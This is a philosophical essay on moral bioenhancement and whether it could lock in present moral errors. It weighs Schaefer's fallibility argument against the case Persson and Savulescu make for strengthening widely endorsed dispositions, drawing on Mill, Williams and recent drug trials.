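# Could moral enhancement lock in present moral errors?

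## Moral enhancement, moral progress and the worry about freezing values

Moral enhancement is an intervention meant to make people's motives, judgement or conduct morally better. Upbringing and education already have this aim, and few people object. Since 2008 philosophers have argued about whether to also use drugs, brain stimulation or genetic changes for this purpose, an approach they call moral bioenhancement. In *Moral enhancement*, Forsberg and Douglas give the typical examples of drugs that reduce aggression, suppress implicit racial biases or increase empathy.

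Anyone who designs a moral enhancement has to start from the moral views of their own time. Some of those views are probably mistaken, since some views of every earlier period look mistaken now. The lock-in objection is that an enhancement that strengthens the dispositions people approve of today (lasting tendencies to feel, judge or act in certain ways) might also strengthen today's mistakes and make them harder to find and correct. Related worries came up early in the debate. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) sorted the arguments in 85 publications and listed sixteen articles under the heading that moral bioenhancement might undermine moral diversity and moral debate.

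### Douglas's definition

The philosopher Thomas Douglas gave one of the debate's founding definitions in *Moral Enhancement* (2008). On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that one can reasonably expect to leave her with morally better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. He defines a motive as a mental or neural state that will cause a person to act if no opposing motive gets in the way. The enhanced person need not have a better character or behave better.

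One difficulty is that philosophers disagree about which motives are good. Some prize sympathy and others correct reasoning, and the right answer may vary from person to person. More sympathy might improve someone who feels little of it but do nothing for someone it already overwhelms. Douglas avoids this difficulty by looking for emotions whose *reduction* would sometimes count as an improvement on any plausible moral theory. He calls them counter-moral emotions and offers two candidates, a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse towards violent aggression. Racial aversion is a bad motive in itself, and it also interferes with good ones. It can bias a person who is trying to weigh two people's claims fairly, and it can limit her sympathy for a member of the group. Douglas admits that aggression is a less clear case, because an aggressive impulse may be what a bystander needs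 when one person attacks another in the street.

The phrase "reasonably expect" in Douglas's definition matters for the lock-in objection, because a change can meet the definition and still make a person's motives worse if the expectation rested on a moral error that everybody shared at the time. Douglas's own example is a man called Smith who has some bad motives, freely chooses to take a pill for the best of reasons and suffers no side effects. Douglas argues that Smith would probably do nothing wrong, but the example involves only one person, whose choice will not lock in a society's moral outlook.

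### The proposal to enhance humanity

Since 2008, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued that human moral psychology evolved under conditions very unlike today's, so people care far more about the near future and those close to them than about strangers and later generations. They think this is dangerous now that technology has made catastrophic harm easy. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, summarises their view that altruism and the sense of justice have biological foundations, and that biomedical means could reinforce both where education falls short. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) conclude that moral bioenhancement "should be sought and applied", and they want it to work alongside moral education. Their programme would strengthen dispositions that most people already praise, and would do so in everyone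 who needs it. The lock-in objection is mainly about programmes on that scale.

### Direct and indirect enhancement

Direct moral enhancement aims to produce particular beliefs, motives or behaviour that the enhancer considers right. For example, a drug that increases empathy relies on someone's prior judgment that more empathy is better, and it works whether or not the person taking it would have reached that conclusion by reasoning.

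A programme of direct moral enhancement would have to choose which traits to strengthen, and that choice would commit it to a moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) illustrates this with three traditions. A follower of Kant might want to strengthen people's capacity to evaluate their motives and act on moral principle, a follower of Aristotle their practical wisdom, and a follower of Hume their empathy or sympathy.

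Indirect moral enhancement targets how people reach moral views, without fixing which views they should reach. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* discusses "Socratic AI" as one such aid. A conversational program of this kind might question a person about her reasons for a moral opinion and leave the verdict to her. She might come away more generous, less generous, or with the same opinion and better grounds for it. Owen Schaefer drew the distinction between direct and indirect enhancement to criticise the direct kind, which he thinks leaves too little room for deliberation.

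In practice, the line between direct and indirect enhancement can blur. Douglas's pill against racial aversion looks direct because it targets one specific emotion, but part of his case for it is that the emotion corrupts reasoning, and removing a source of bias sounds indirect. Kudlek describes an intermediate proposal by Earp and colleagues, which would enhance the ability to recognise when empathy is appropriate and to feel it or hold it back accordingly. On their account, simply having more empathy is no improvement, since empathy can mislead. Enhancing this ability would leave more to the person's judgement than a fixed dose of empathy would, but it still presupposes that somebody can tell good empathic judgement from bad.

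### Moral progress

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, practices or institutions. The standard examples are the abolition of slavery, the extension of the vote and other rights to women, and the abandonment of many cruel punishments. Beliefs and practices need not improve together. A government can ban a practice that most citizens still think harmless, and public opinion may change a generation later, if at all.

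Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell see a common feature in such cases, which is that morality becomes more "inclusivist", taking in people and other beings whom an earlier morality left out. In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2019) accept Buchanan and Powell's evolutionary explanation of this change "as far as it goes", but argue that it cannot account for inclusiveness in the full sense those two intend.

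Calling any of this progress is awkward because the judgement always comes from people living after the change. A sixteenth-century magistrate who thought public mutilation a just penalty would probably have seen its disappearance as laxity, not improvement. Whatever moral errors people hold today likewise look to them like sound morality, so a well-meaning enhancer would have no special reason to leave them out.

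### Three things that an enhancement could freeze

"Freezing values" can refer to the content of moral beliefs, the strength of dispositions, or the capacity to revise either. One can be frozen without the others, and much of the disagreement over lock-in depends on which of them a given enhancement would affect.

Suppose a woman takes a treatment that permanently fixes her sympathy at a high level, so that any creature's suffering moves her strongly. She believes that fish feel no pain, so angling does not trouble her. Years later, research persuades her that fish do feel pain, and she comes to think angling is wrong. Her moral belief has reversed even though her disposition has not changed. If anything, the fixed sympathy helped, because without it she might not have cared that fish feel pain.

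That example works because sympathy is a general disposition, which a person can extend to new objects as she learns more. Other dispositions, such as reverence for a particular authority or disgust at a particular sexual practice, have much of their content built in. Fixing one of these comes close to fixing a belief. A person whose disgust is fixed, for example, will keep feeling that the practice is wrong whatever arguments she hears. So we need to ask how specific a disposition is, as well as whether an enhancement strengthens it.

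Moral enhancement could also reduce revisability, meaning how easily a person or a society can notice that a moral view is wrong and change it. A treatment that made people uncomfortable whenever they disagreed with their neighbours would do this without installing any moral belief, and it would work equally well in a society of slaveholders and a society of abolitionists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possibility of this kind in its discussion of authenticity, where it says a "pro-social enhancement" might leave someone more conformist, less reflective or easier to manipulate with propaganda. Such damage is worse for moral correction than a mistaken belief, since people can correct a mistaken belief as long as they can examine it.

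Societies also sometimes drop a moral view that many of their members never gave up, because those members die and younger people think differently. An enhancement that locked in the dispositions of one generation of adults would still allow this kind of change, but one that passed to their children might prevent it.

### How far the technology has got

Medicine is still a long way from moral enhancement of this kind. In 2008, Douglas thought that drugs or other methods acting on simple emotional drives might arrive in the "medium term", by which he meant roughly the next hundred years. He pointed to early findings that linked aggression to a variant of one gene and to the brain's serotonin system, but the evidence since then does not suggest that such methods are close.

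Oxytocin, a hormone with a role in social bonding, was for some years the favourite candidate for moral enhancement. According to a 2026 review, *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, drugs have small to moderate effects on empathy, which depend heavily on context and last poorly outside structured therapy. Early small studies of oxytocin raised hopes, but a later meta-analysis of more than 1,100 participants found only small effects on empathy. The evidence that oxytocin increases trust is also weak. *How factors of the therapeutic alliance interact with oxytocin neurotransmission in psychotherapy* describes one experiment that found more trust in an investment game after a nasal dose, a later team that could not reproduce the result with a similar design, and a critical review that found no robust evidence of a general effect. In *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect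 moral attitudes or judgments*, Martinez, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that lorazepam, a common sedative, had no significant effect on either.

One recent trial is harder to dismiss. In *Beyond attention*, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026), including Savulescu, gave healthy adults a single dose of methylphenidate (Ritalin), atomoxetine (another attention drug) or a placebo. The 151 participants then rolled a die 25 times in private and reported the results. Each roll had a 50% chance of winning £1, so honest reports would average 50% wins. The placebo group claimed 61%, which implies that they reported more than one in five losing rolls as wins. The methylphenidate group claimed 53.7%, which implies that they did so for fewer than one in ten. Atomoxetine made no significant difference.

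This is a large effect, but it comes from one dose, one laboratory game and about fifty people in each group. It also does not fit Douglas's definition well. Participants behaved more honestly in one setting, but methylphenidate did not significantly change how much of a £20 endowment they gave to charity, so the trial does not show that their motives improved in general. Ritalin was also not designed as a moral drug. When Kappes and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans to predict the result, only 11.7% expected a substantial fall in cheating.

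No country runs a programme to enhance the morals of its population, and it is unclear what means such a programme would use. Specker and colleagues complained in 2014 that many writers overestimated what was feasible, and urged them to drop scenarios about "the whole of humanity" in favour of treatments for particular moral pathologies. Eberl and Ajibola (2025), in *Can We Biotechnologically Construct a Morally Better Human?*, are more sympathetic to the idea in principle, but they think the practical obstacles could prove insurmountable if the means went on open sale. One obstacle they identify is that treatments would need to change a person's moral disposition stably. That stability could also make lock-in possible, since an enhancement that wore off within hours could not lock in present moral errors.

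### Where the positions part

Writers on the subject take roughly four positions. Some critics hold that strengthening approved dispositions would stop people from correcting moral errors. Persson and Savulescu, among others, would strengthen widely endorsed dispositions anyway, because they think leaving people as they are is more dangerous. Schaefer's distinction allows a middle course, which is to enhance reasoning and openness without steering people toward particular conclusions. Others doubt that traits matter as much as these positions assume, because they think moral progress has depended more on institutions.

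Much of the dispute depends on questions that history and psychology can help answer: what past campaigns to reform character would have made permanent if they had had the means, whether moral progress needs dissenters and angry people, and how a uniform enhancement would affect moral variation, the differences in moral views and dispositions within a population. It also matters whether anyone could undo an enhancement, especially a germline change, which descendants can inherit, and whether enhanced people would still want to. Defenders of enhancement suspect that the objection rests on status quo bias, a preference for the present mixture of human traits merely because it is the present one. Artificial intelligence offers a comparison, since some fear it could entrench one set of values for a very long time without altering anybody's brain.

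## The case that enhancing approved dispositions would stop moral correction

The most developed version of the lock-in objection comes from Owen Schaefer. In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer (2015) argues that a large programme of direct moral enhancement would reduce moral disagreement, and that a society needs such disagreement to find out where it has gone wrong. His argument amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

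1. The people who design a moral enhancement are as fallible about morality as anybody else.
2. Societies find their moral errors through dissent, because a view that nobody challenges goes unexamined.
3. A widespread programme of direct moral enhancement reduces dissent from the views that its designers hold.
4. Such a programme therefore takes away the means of correcting whatever errors those views contain.

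Advocates of moral enhancement can hardly deny the first premise. They already think that people make moral mistakes, since otherwise there would be nothing to enhance, and they have no obvious reason to exempt themselves. But fallibility only means that error is possible, and the objection becomes more worrying if serious error is likely.

### How likely it is that present morality contains serious errors

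Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that Western societies, and the United States in particular, are very likely committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. By a moral catastrophe he means serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that happens on a large scale and involves many members of society.

Williams's inductive argument starts from history. Nearly every past society oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or birth, fought unnecessary wars, or routinely tortured prisoners. Williams suspects that many of those responsible sincerely thought they were right. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, but they considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. That was progress, but they could not see how much more was needed. Williams adds that his own parents grew up when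 people took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are the right ones, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he doubts that any one generation is so special.

The objection that this argument judges the past by present values does little to help the case for enhancement. Every society finds fault with its predecessors by its own standards, so a long record of apparent error might show only that values change. But if our judgements about the past are right, almost every society has had terrible blind spots, and ours has no special claim to be an exception. If those judgements are wrong, present morality is mistaken about matters as grave as slavery and torture.

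The disjunctive argument does not depend on history. Williams lists many separate questions on which a society could be catastrophically wrong, such as who has moral standing, how severely to punish, how to distribute wealth, and how much to help the very poor abroad or future generations. On many of them, it could be wrong in more than one direction. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million murders a year for decades. If consciousness is what counts, the slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year may be a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter morally, a culture that teaches women to carry accidental pregnancies to term has disrupted many lives for no good reason.

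Suppose someone is 95% confident on each of 15 such questions that society is not catastrophically wrong. If the questions are independent, the probability that society is not catastrophically wrong about any of them is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%. She should therefore think there is about a 54% chance that society is catastrophically wrong about at least one, even though she is confident about each one.

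The result depends on the assumption that the errors are independent. If a single flaw in moral thinking lay behind all 15 possible errors, either all of them would be real or none would, and the chance of at least one could be as low as 5%. If no two of them could be real at once, the chance would be 75%. Williams considers his figure conservative because a full list would be much longer than 15, some of the errors are more probable than 5%, and opposite errors, such as punishing too harshly and too leniently, exclude each other.

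Neither argument identifies the errors, though. A society might be catastrophically wrong about prisons and still be right that kindness is good. Some of the mistakes Williams has in mind are factual, such as a false belief about what harms children, and a drug that increased sympathy would not obviously entrench those. His arguments give a good general reason to preserve the means of moral correction, but no particular reason to distrust the dispositions that Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen.

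### Acting on an opinion and forbidding its refutation

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defends freedom of discussion by arguing that a fallible person's confidence in an opinion is reasonable only if critics have been free to try to prove him wrong. He is answering the objection that governments could do nothing if fallibility were enough to condemn a policy, since they also levy taxes and fight wars on the strength of opinions that may be false. Mill replies that a person may presume an opinion is true because everyone has had the chance to contest it and nobody has refuted it, but may not assume it is true in order to stop anyone from refuting it.

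This argument rests on Mill's view of why human judgement deserves any trust. He thought that people are often wrong, and that whole ages are as fallible as individuals, but that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience alone is not enough, because people have to argue about what it shows.

Williams gives a political example that fits Mill's distinction. In 1861 the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the matter. By leaving slavery legal, Congress would only have been acting on its own bad opinion, but this amendment, if the states had ratified it, would have left later majorities with no legal way to act on a better one. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they should have recognised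 that they might be wrong.

Schaefer thinks widespread direct enhancement falls on the wrong side of Mill's line. He adds that even someone who believes morals have declined should want society to be able to change its views, because otherwise it could not return to the better morals of the past.

Enhancement could in one respect be worse than the censorship and persecution that Mill had in mind. Mill did not believe that truth always survives persecution. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and failed each time. But he thought that, over the ages, people would usually rediscover a true opinion until it reappeared when conditions were favourable. Rediscovery remains possible under persecution because new people keep being born with the capacity to think the forbidden thought. An enhancement given to every generation might prevent it, though no existing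 drug comes close to doing so. *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, Schaefer's Oxford thesis (2014), similarly suggests that biological methods could restrict the thinking of contrary ideas as well as their spread.

An enhancer might also answer that she makes no claim to moral truth and only wants to strengthen traits that are useful to society. Mill argues that an opinion's usefulness is itself a matter of opinion and needs just as much discussion. His example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considers one of the gentlest and wisest of rulers. Marcus Aurelius persecuted the Christians because he believed that reverence for the Roman gods held society together. Mill thinks he was disastrously wrong about which beliefs society needed. Schaefer borrows the example but concedes that his own objection may not be decisive if humanity's survival depends on an enhancement programme.

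### What the objection covers

Schaefer directs his argument at programmes meant to improve a large part of a society. He leaves aside Douglas's weaker claim that an individual may enhance himself.

The objection also applies to programmes that are not compulsory. A programme could work through subsidies, propaganda, dogmatic teaching in schools, or a ban on interventions that the state considers harmful to morals. Schaefer would still worry if several private organisations each promoted their own enhancement, partly because rich organisations have an incentive to push people towards whatever serves the organisation.

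His thesis explains why two older ways of changing moral conduct, argument and punishment, largely avoid this problem. People who argue also aim to reduce disagreement, but they leave the listener to decide, and anyone can reopen the question later with a better argument. Punishment changes what it is prudent to do. A thief who stops stealing because he fears prison can still think the property laws are unjust and campaign to change them.

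Schaefer has two further complaints about direct enhancement that are easy to confuse with lock-in. He thinks that moral deliberation is valuable in itself, and that people who no longer disagree will do less of it. He also thinks that a person's motives should be her own, and that direct enhancement replaces her will with the enhancer's. An enhancer who knew every moral truth would have no errors to lock in, but Schaefer says that both complaints would still apply. Rejecting them therefore doesn't weaken the argument from fallibility.

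### Whether fewer contrary motives means less dissent

The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. Schaefer argues that an enhancer who attaches people more strongly to certain ideas or motives must reduce the contrary ones, at least relatively. He calls this reduction "extensionally equivalent" to suppressing dissent, meaning that both lead people to endorse or follow the contrary ideas less than before.

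Having fewer dissenters cannot by itself be the harm, because successful persuasion also reduces their number. When abolitionists won their argument, fewer people defended slavery, and nobody would call that suppression. Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved. He called this narrowing of opinion "inevitable and indispensable", although he thought it dangerous where the opinions were false. Schaefer likewise does not object if people agree more because they reason better.

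A better explanation is that it matters why dissent disappears. Open argument tends, very imperfectly, to draw people away from views with weaker reasons behind them. A drug that weakens a motive does so in everyone who responds to it, including anyone whose motive reflected something important that the enhancer had missed. The premise is stronger as the claim that widespread direct enhancement reduces dissent *whether or not the dissenters are right*.

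Even so, the premise equates a contrary motive with a contrary opinion. A man with a violent temper is not usually arguing that violence is permissible, so calming him removes no argument from public debate. If an enhancement strengthened one motive and left everyone's beliefs unchanged, people could apparently go on disagreeing about morality as before.

Schaefer has two answers to this. First, he argues that changing people's desires and emotions would change their beliefs too, because desires and emotions strongly affect judgements, especially the intuitive judgements on which people build their considered views. This is plausible, but he cites no evidence on how large the effect would be. Second, for enhancements that aim only at behaviour, he finds it hard to imagine how an enhancer could get most people to comply with a moral standard without also getting them to agree with it.

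The second answer seems too strong. People often fall short of standards they already accept, and an enhancement could help them do better without changing their minds. The participants in the Ritalin trial who cheated less presumably did not need to be convinced that cheating was wrong. Schaefer allows for part of this, because he counts a programme as indirect if it merely helps people act on their own considered moral views, and he exempts such programmes from the objection.

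The effect also depends on which motive the enhancement strengthens. In a 1780s port that lived off the slave trade, for example, if all the citizens became more sensitive to suffering while their beliefs stayed the same, more of them would probably begin to doubt the trade. If they became more deferential to lawful authority, fewer would voice doubts. The town's respectable people might well have approved of both changes, so Schaefer's step looks right for deference but fails for sensitivity to suffering.

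The second change could suppress dissent without altering beliefs. A deferential citizen of the port might still believe that the trade is unjust but never say so in public, so other people could not learn from the objection. Mill described a similar effect of social intolerance in the England of his day. He thought it did not root out any opinions but led people to disguise them, so that heretical ideas survived in small circles without influencing anyone else.

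The third premise is therefore most plausible for dispositions that affect dissent, such as conformity, deference and dislike of conflict. It is also plausible for dispositions with much of their moral content built in. It is much less plausible for general sympathy, and its plausibility for the impulse towards violence depends on how often that impulse contributes to justified protest.

### How much dissent correction needs

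Enhancement could also reduce dissent without removing the means of correction. Schaefer puts the danger more strongly in his thesis than in the later article, writing that true moral uniformity would leave people "locked in" to whatever they now believe, and that within a generation or two they might see no point in debating questions that once divided them. But he admits that complete stagnation would require immense and probably coercive policies. He falls back on the claim that direct enhancement is bad to the extent that it impedes moral progress. This is easier to defend, since a few dissenters may be enough to start a correction if other people are still willing to listen.

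In the thesis, Schaefer also considers leaving some people unenhanced so that they can dissent, but thinks this would only partly solve the problem. If most voters in a democracy were enhanced, they could form a party and govern permanently, and they would be too united and too confident in their moral intuitions for the rest to persuade them. This argument assumes a great deal about what the enhancement does. People who have all become more altruistic can still disagree about taxes, abortion or war, and there is no obvious reason why they would vote together.

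A small loss of dissent could still grow. In *Challenges for Moral Enhancement*, an early research proposal, Schaefer describes "self-validating cycles". People who favour moral enhancement presumably think that it is morally right to favour it. By their own standards, then, making others favour it too would be an improvement, and those others would have the same reason to continue. Each round of enhancement would increase support for the next. However, this would happen only if the enhancement changed people's attitudes to enhancement itself, which is a much more specific effect than calming aggression or increasing empathy.

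### Whether the objection needs moral realism

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them. Williams says he is writing mainly for fellow realists, and he accepts that someone could escape his disjunctive argument by rejecting realism. If there are no moral facts, a society cannot be unknowingly wrong about them. The first premise of the lock-in objection seems open to the same reply.

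The objection fails on some non-realist views. Subjectivists hold that moral truth depends on people's attitudes. Schaefer discusses a version suggested by the philosopher Jamie Dreier, on which the relevant attitudes are those that people have here and now. This makes present morality correct by definition, and Schaefer points out that it might even imply that we should lock present views in. Error theorists, who think that ordinary moral claims are all false, agree that people are mistaken but have no true moral view for them to move towards.

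Expressivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes and do not state facts, have more to work with. As Schaefer explains, Simon Blackburn has tried to make sense of moral mistakes in terms of which moral sensibilities it would be better or worse to have, where "better" itself expresses approval. On such a view, a person can worry that she would disapprove of some of her own attitudes if she understood more. This suggests a version of the objection that does without moral facts:

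1. People today hold some moral attitudes that they would give up if they knew more, reasoned more consistently and listened to everyone affected.
2. They often discover which attitudes these are by encountering people who feel or think differently.
3. Some widespread programmes of direct enhancement would make such encounters rarer, whichever attitudes would have survived them.
4. Those programmes would therefore tend to leave people with attitudes that, by their own standards, they would be better off without.

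The non-realist version covers fewer errors than the realist one. A realist can say that a slave society is wrong even if its slaveholders would still endorse slavery after any amount of information and reflection. On the non-realist version, these slaveholders have nothing to correct by their own standards, though other people can still condemn them and try to stop them.

Anyone who presses the objection also has to specify whose standards count. An enhancement might change what people would endorse on reflection, leaving them content with attitudes they would previously have wanted to lose. By their new standards, nothing has gone wrong. A non-realist who presses the objection therefore has to judge the programme by the standards people had before it began, and explain why those should take priority.

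## The case for strengthening widely endorsed dispositions anyway

A defender of moral enhancement can agree that locking in present errors would be bad and still support a large programme. She may think that leaving human psychology as it is would be more dangerous, or she may doubt that the traits she wants to strengthen contain serious errors. She can also point out that schools already instil approved dispositions, and that societies can lose the moral gains they have made.

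### Catastrophe and the emperor's emergency

Persson and Savulescu begin their argument from catastrophe with the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Most people who drive could kill several others on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. A rescuer can save people only if they already face a threat that she is able to remove. A person's life also depends on many conditions, so removing one can be enough to kill him, but securing one won't keep him alive unless the others also hold.

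Technology makes this asymmetry much more dangerous. A few states have been able to destroy the world since the mid-twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu expect biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and cyberterrorism to give similar power to many more people, perhaps millions. They use the term "Ultimate Harm" for making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. In a population of billions, they argue, somebody will want to cause this even if only a tiny fraction of people are that malicious.

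Other dangers, such as inaction on climate change and global poverty, can arise without malice. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, attribute this inaction partly to the narrowness of human concern, which also favours identifiable people over statistical lives. They note that rich democracies officially hold that all human beings have equal worth, but only a few have reached the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income to reduce global inequality.

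If they are right, a defender can quickly answer the lock-in objection by pointing out that an extinct society makes no moral progress. Schaefer responds to this argument with Mill's example of Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted the Christians and also thought he was dealing with an emergency. According to *On Liberty*, the emperor knew that Roman society was in a deplorable state and could not see what would hold it together if the old religion went. Mill adds that Marcus Aurelius had every justification for punishing Christians that a Christian of Mill's own day had for punishing atheists. So an intelligent and conscientious ruler's conviction that survival requires moral unity is weak evidence that it does.

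Schaefer also argues that a society that gives up its means of correcting errors to escape one catastrophe may be unable to avert the next. Suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction this century from 10% to 8%, but makes errors harder to correct and so raises the risk in every later century from 1% to 1.5%. After five more centuries, the society's chance of having survived is slightly lower than without the programme (85.3% against 85.6%). If the later risk rose only to 1.01%, the programme would take more than two hundred centuries to lower the overall chance of survival. Schaefer's reply therefore depends on how much the programme hinders correction, which he does not estimate.

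The comparison with Rome is also imperfect. Marcus Aurelius held a doubtful theory about which beliefs keep a society together, but nobody needs such a theory to see that nuclear weapons are dangerous. Persson and Savulescu's doubtful claim is that more altruism and a stronger sense of justice would reduce the danger.

Persson and Savulescu's account of why human psychology falls short is also doubtful. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021) argue in *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* that human behaviour is so flexible that a theorist can find an "outdated" instinct to match almost any political programme. Their main example is the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that the demand for a just distribution was a relic of life in small hunting bands and a threat to market society. Persson and Savulescu give a similar account of small bands, but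 they want to *strengthen* the sense of justice. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio do not think a theory fails just because the theorist's values guide which instincts it condemns. They also observe that Persson and Savulescu identify the dangers of modern technology without any help from evolution. The case for urgency could be made without the evolutionary account, but it would then need other evidence that biomedical treatment would help.

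Persson and Savulescu admit that the techniques are not imminent and may come too late. In 2017 they called their proposal "cautious", meaning that biomedical means are likely to be one indispensable means among others, and that it is too early to say how effective they would be. For now, then, the argument from urgency supports research, which does not lock in moral errors. Justifying a mass programme would require an effective treatment and, at least where the danger comes from a few malicious people, near-universal uptake.

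### Traits that almost every moral view approves

A defender might avoid the problem of moral error by choosing targets that hardly anyone disputes. Persson and Savulescu choose altruism and the sense of justice. By altruism they mean the capacity to imagine vividly what another person feels, along with a concern that she feel good and not suffer. Douglas chose racial aversion and violent aggression for the same reason. His choice is hard to defend to a strict Kantian, who may give feelings no direct role in moral motivation. But according to *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement*, even a Kantian could see some use in treating these two emotions, because they cloud moral reasoning.

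Some defenders turn this idea into a rule for public policy. Citizens disagree about abortion, taxation and war, but state schools still teach civility and the criminal law punishes theft, because every reasonable moral outlook supports both. Similarly, a state could limit its support to enhancements that socialists, libertarians and moral conservatives would all count as improvements. On this proposal, a "reasonable" outlook must treat persons as moral equals in some sense, which rules out neo-Nazism and apartheid. The state could then support treatments for sadism, prejudice against outsiders, impulsive violence, weakness of will, and the inability to stay focused on unpleasant facts such as starving children or the worst factory farms. Individuals and parents could go further, so a progressive might choose greater compassion for the needy and a conservative a stronger sense of personal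 responsibility.

Schaefer answers that people agree on these traits only in vague terms. An enhancer needs some view of what benefits people to increase altruism precisely, and a view of what justice is to strengthen the sense of justice. Philosophers disagree about both. She also has to decide how strong each trait should be relative to the others. Morality may demand more altruism than most people show, but nobody knows how much more, and people disagree about when violence is justified.

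A doctor might have one free bed and two patients, one gravely ill and the other waiting much longer. Compassion favours the first patient, while one idea of fairness favours the second. A treatment that strengthened both dispositions, but compassion more, would tend to make the doctor choose the sicker patient in such cases. If every doctor took it, the profession would have adopted a policy on a disputed question without debating it.

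Persson and Savulescu have a partial reply. They accept that morality needs some aggression, because anger at an offence may make the offender change. They say the anger should be proportionate to the offence and aimed at people who deserve it, and that the sense of justice ensures this. So one trait can regulate another, and the enhancer need not decide in advance how strong every trait should be. But this reply relies mostly on the sense of justice, and Hayek's example shows that people disagree even about whether parts of that sense are worth keeping.

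Another weakness of relying on consensus is that it protects only against errors that some reasonable people have already noticed, not against errors they all share. An English government applying this policy in 1750 would have consulted Anglicans and Dissenters, Whigs and Tories. Nearly all of them would have agreed that a wife should obey her husband, so the government would probably have approved a treatment for disobedient wives. Present standards also determine which outlooks count as reasonable.

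Even so, most of the defects on the modern list, such as prejudice against outsiders and inattention to suffering, differ from wifely disobedience because they help stop people noticing that they are wronging someone. A programme that reduced them might lock in the wrong balance between values, but it would probably also help people discover other errors. Reducing these particular defects is therefore safer than reducing whatever a society happens to consider a defect.

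### Targets for an enhancer who may have the wrong moral theory

Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, starts from the premise that people attempting moral enhancement do not know which moral theory is correct, how human moral psychology works in detail, or what their changes will do in the long run. He wants a way of choosing what to enhance that has "practical robustness to moral uncertainty", meaning that it is unlikely to recommend anything catastrophic even if the moral theory behind it is wrong or incomplete. He thinks a theory of the virtues meets this standard best, where virtues are stable traits that lead to good, however one defines the good.

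Fabiano gives the example of Jim, who is about to take a pill that will make him more cooperative and more likely to pursue whatever outcome brings the largest total benefit. Someone who chose enhancement targets by a simple utilitarian theory would tell Jim to take as much of the pill as his cooperativeness required. Someone who thought in terms of virtues would first ask what the pill does to his other traits. Fabiano worries that people who cooperate better with one another may also favour their own group more and cooperate less well with other groups, which would be a serious failure in a programme meant to prevent nuclear war.

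Virtue ethics often fails to tell people what to do when virtues conflict, and Fabiano counts this familiar complaint as an advantage for moral enhancement. A utilitarian theory that contains a mistake will still produce instructions, including about what kind of people to create, whereas an incomplete theory of the virtues will sometimes give no answer, so the enhancer has to stop and think. Fabiano considers this much safer when a change may be hard to reverse. He concludes that deep changes to human moral traits would be extremely desirable if such a framework guided them.

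Fabiano's approach improves on choosing one trait and increasing it as far as possible. But it protects better against mistakes in moral theory than against mistakes in moral intuition, because it starts from well-researched traits that are "intuitively morally desirable". Many eighteenth-century employers would have found obedience in servants intuitively desirable. An enhancer who followed Fabiano would avoid making servants fanatically obedient and would check how greater obedience affected their honesty and courage, but might still make them more obedient.

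### What drugs would add to moral education

Douglas argues that biomedical means need no special justification by comparing Smith, who takes a pill to reduce a bad emotion, with Jones, who reduces the same kind of emotion by reflection and effort. It seems clear that Jones has a moral reason to improve herself. Douglas asks why, and the natural answers are that she will have better motives and that she may be acting out of concern for others. Both could also be true of Smith.

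Parents and schools already try to make nearly every child honest, fair and considerate, and they begin before the child can judge what she is learning. If strengthening approved dispositions across a population blocks moral progress, compulsory schooling should already have blocked it.

Schaefer partly accepts the parallel, since he counts moral instruction in state schools as one way a government could carry out widespread direct enhancement. But he thinks biological means usually leave people less control than argument or punishment does. A drug alters a person's brain before she can consider the matter. If she knows about its effect, she can try to discount the changed intuitions, but only afterwards. Schaefer admits the difference is one of degree, because some psychological manipulation also bypasses reasoning.

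Persson and Savulescu think biomedical means could add motivation to do what is right. Education can teach people what that is, but many who know it still act out of selfishness, favouritism towards relatives or dislike of outsiders. As evidence, they mention how little people have improved morally since the time of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates compared with the progress of technology, though this is more of an impression than a measurement.

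The philosopher John Harris has a higher opinion of traditional methods. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, he argues that education, public disapproval and better knowledge have dramatically reduced racism over the last hundred years. He thinks racial aversion probably rests on false beliefs, which evidence can correct, and doubts that it is a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. Douglas replies in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, defending the idea that direct means could weaken such emotions. Persson and Savulescu agree with Harris that knowledge helps against racism, but think some hostility towards outsiders remains after people learn that racist beliefs are false.

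This dispute complicates the comparison with education. There would be little reason to develop drugs unless they worked better than lessons, but if they worked much better, the record of schooling would be little guide to their safety. Societies have corrected some of what schools taught partly because schools are bad at instilling dispositions. Pupils forget or rebel, and some grow up to campaign against what their teachers believed. A method that worked on nearly every pupil would remove that accidental safeguard.

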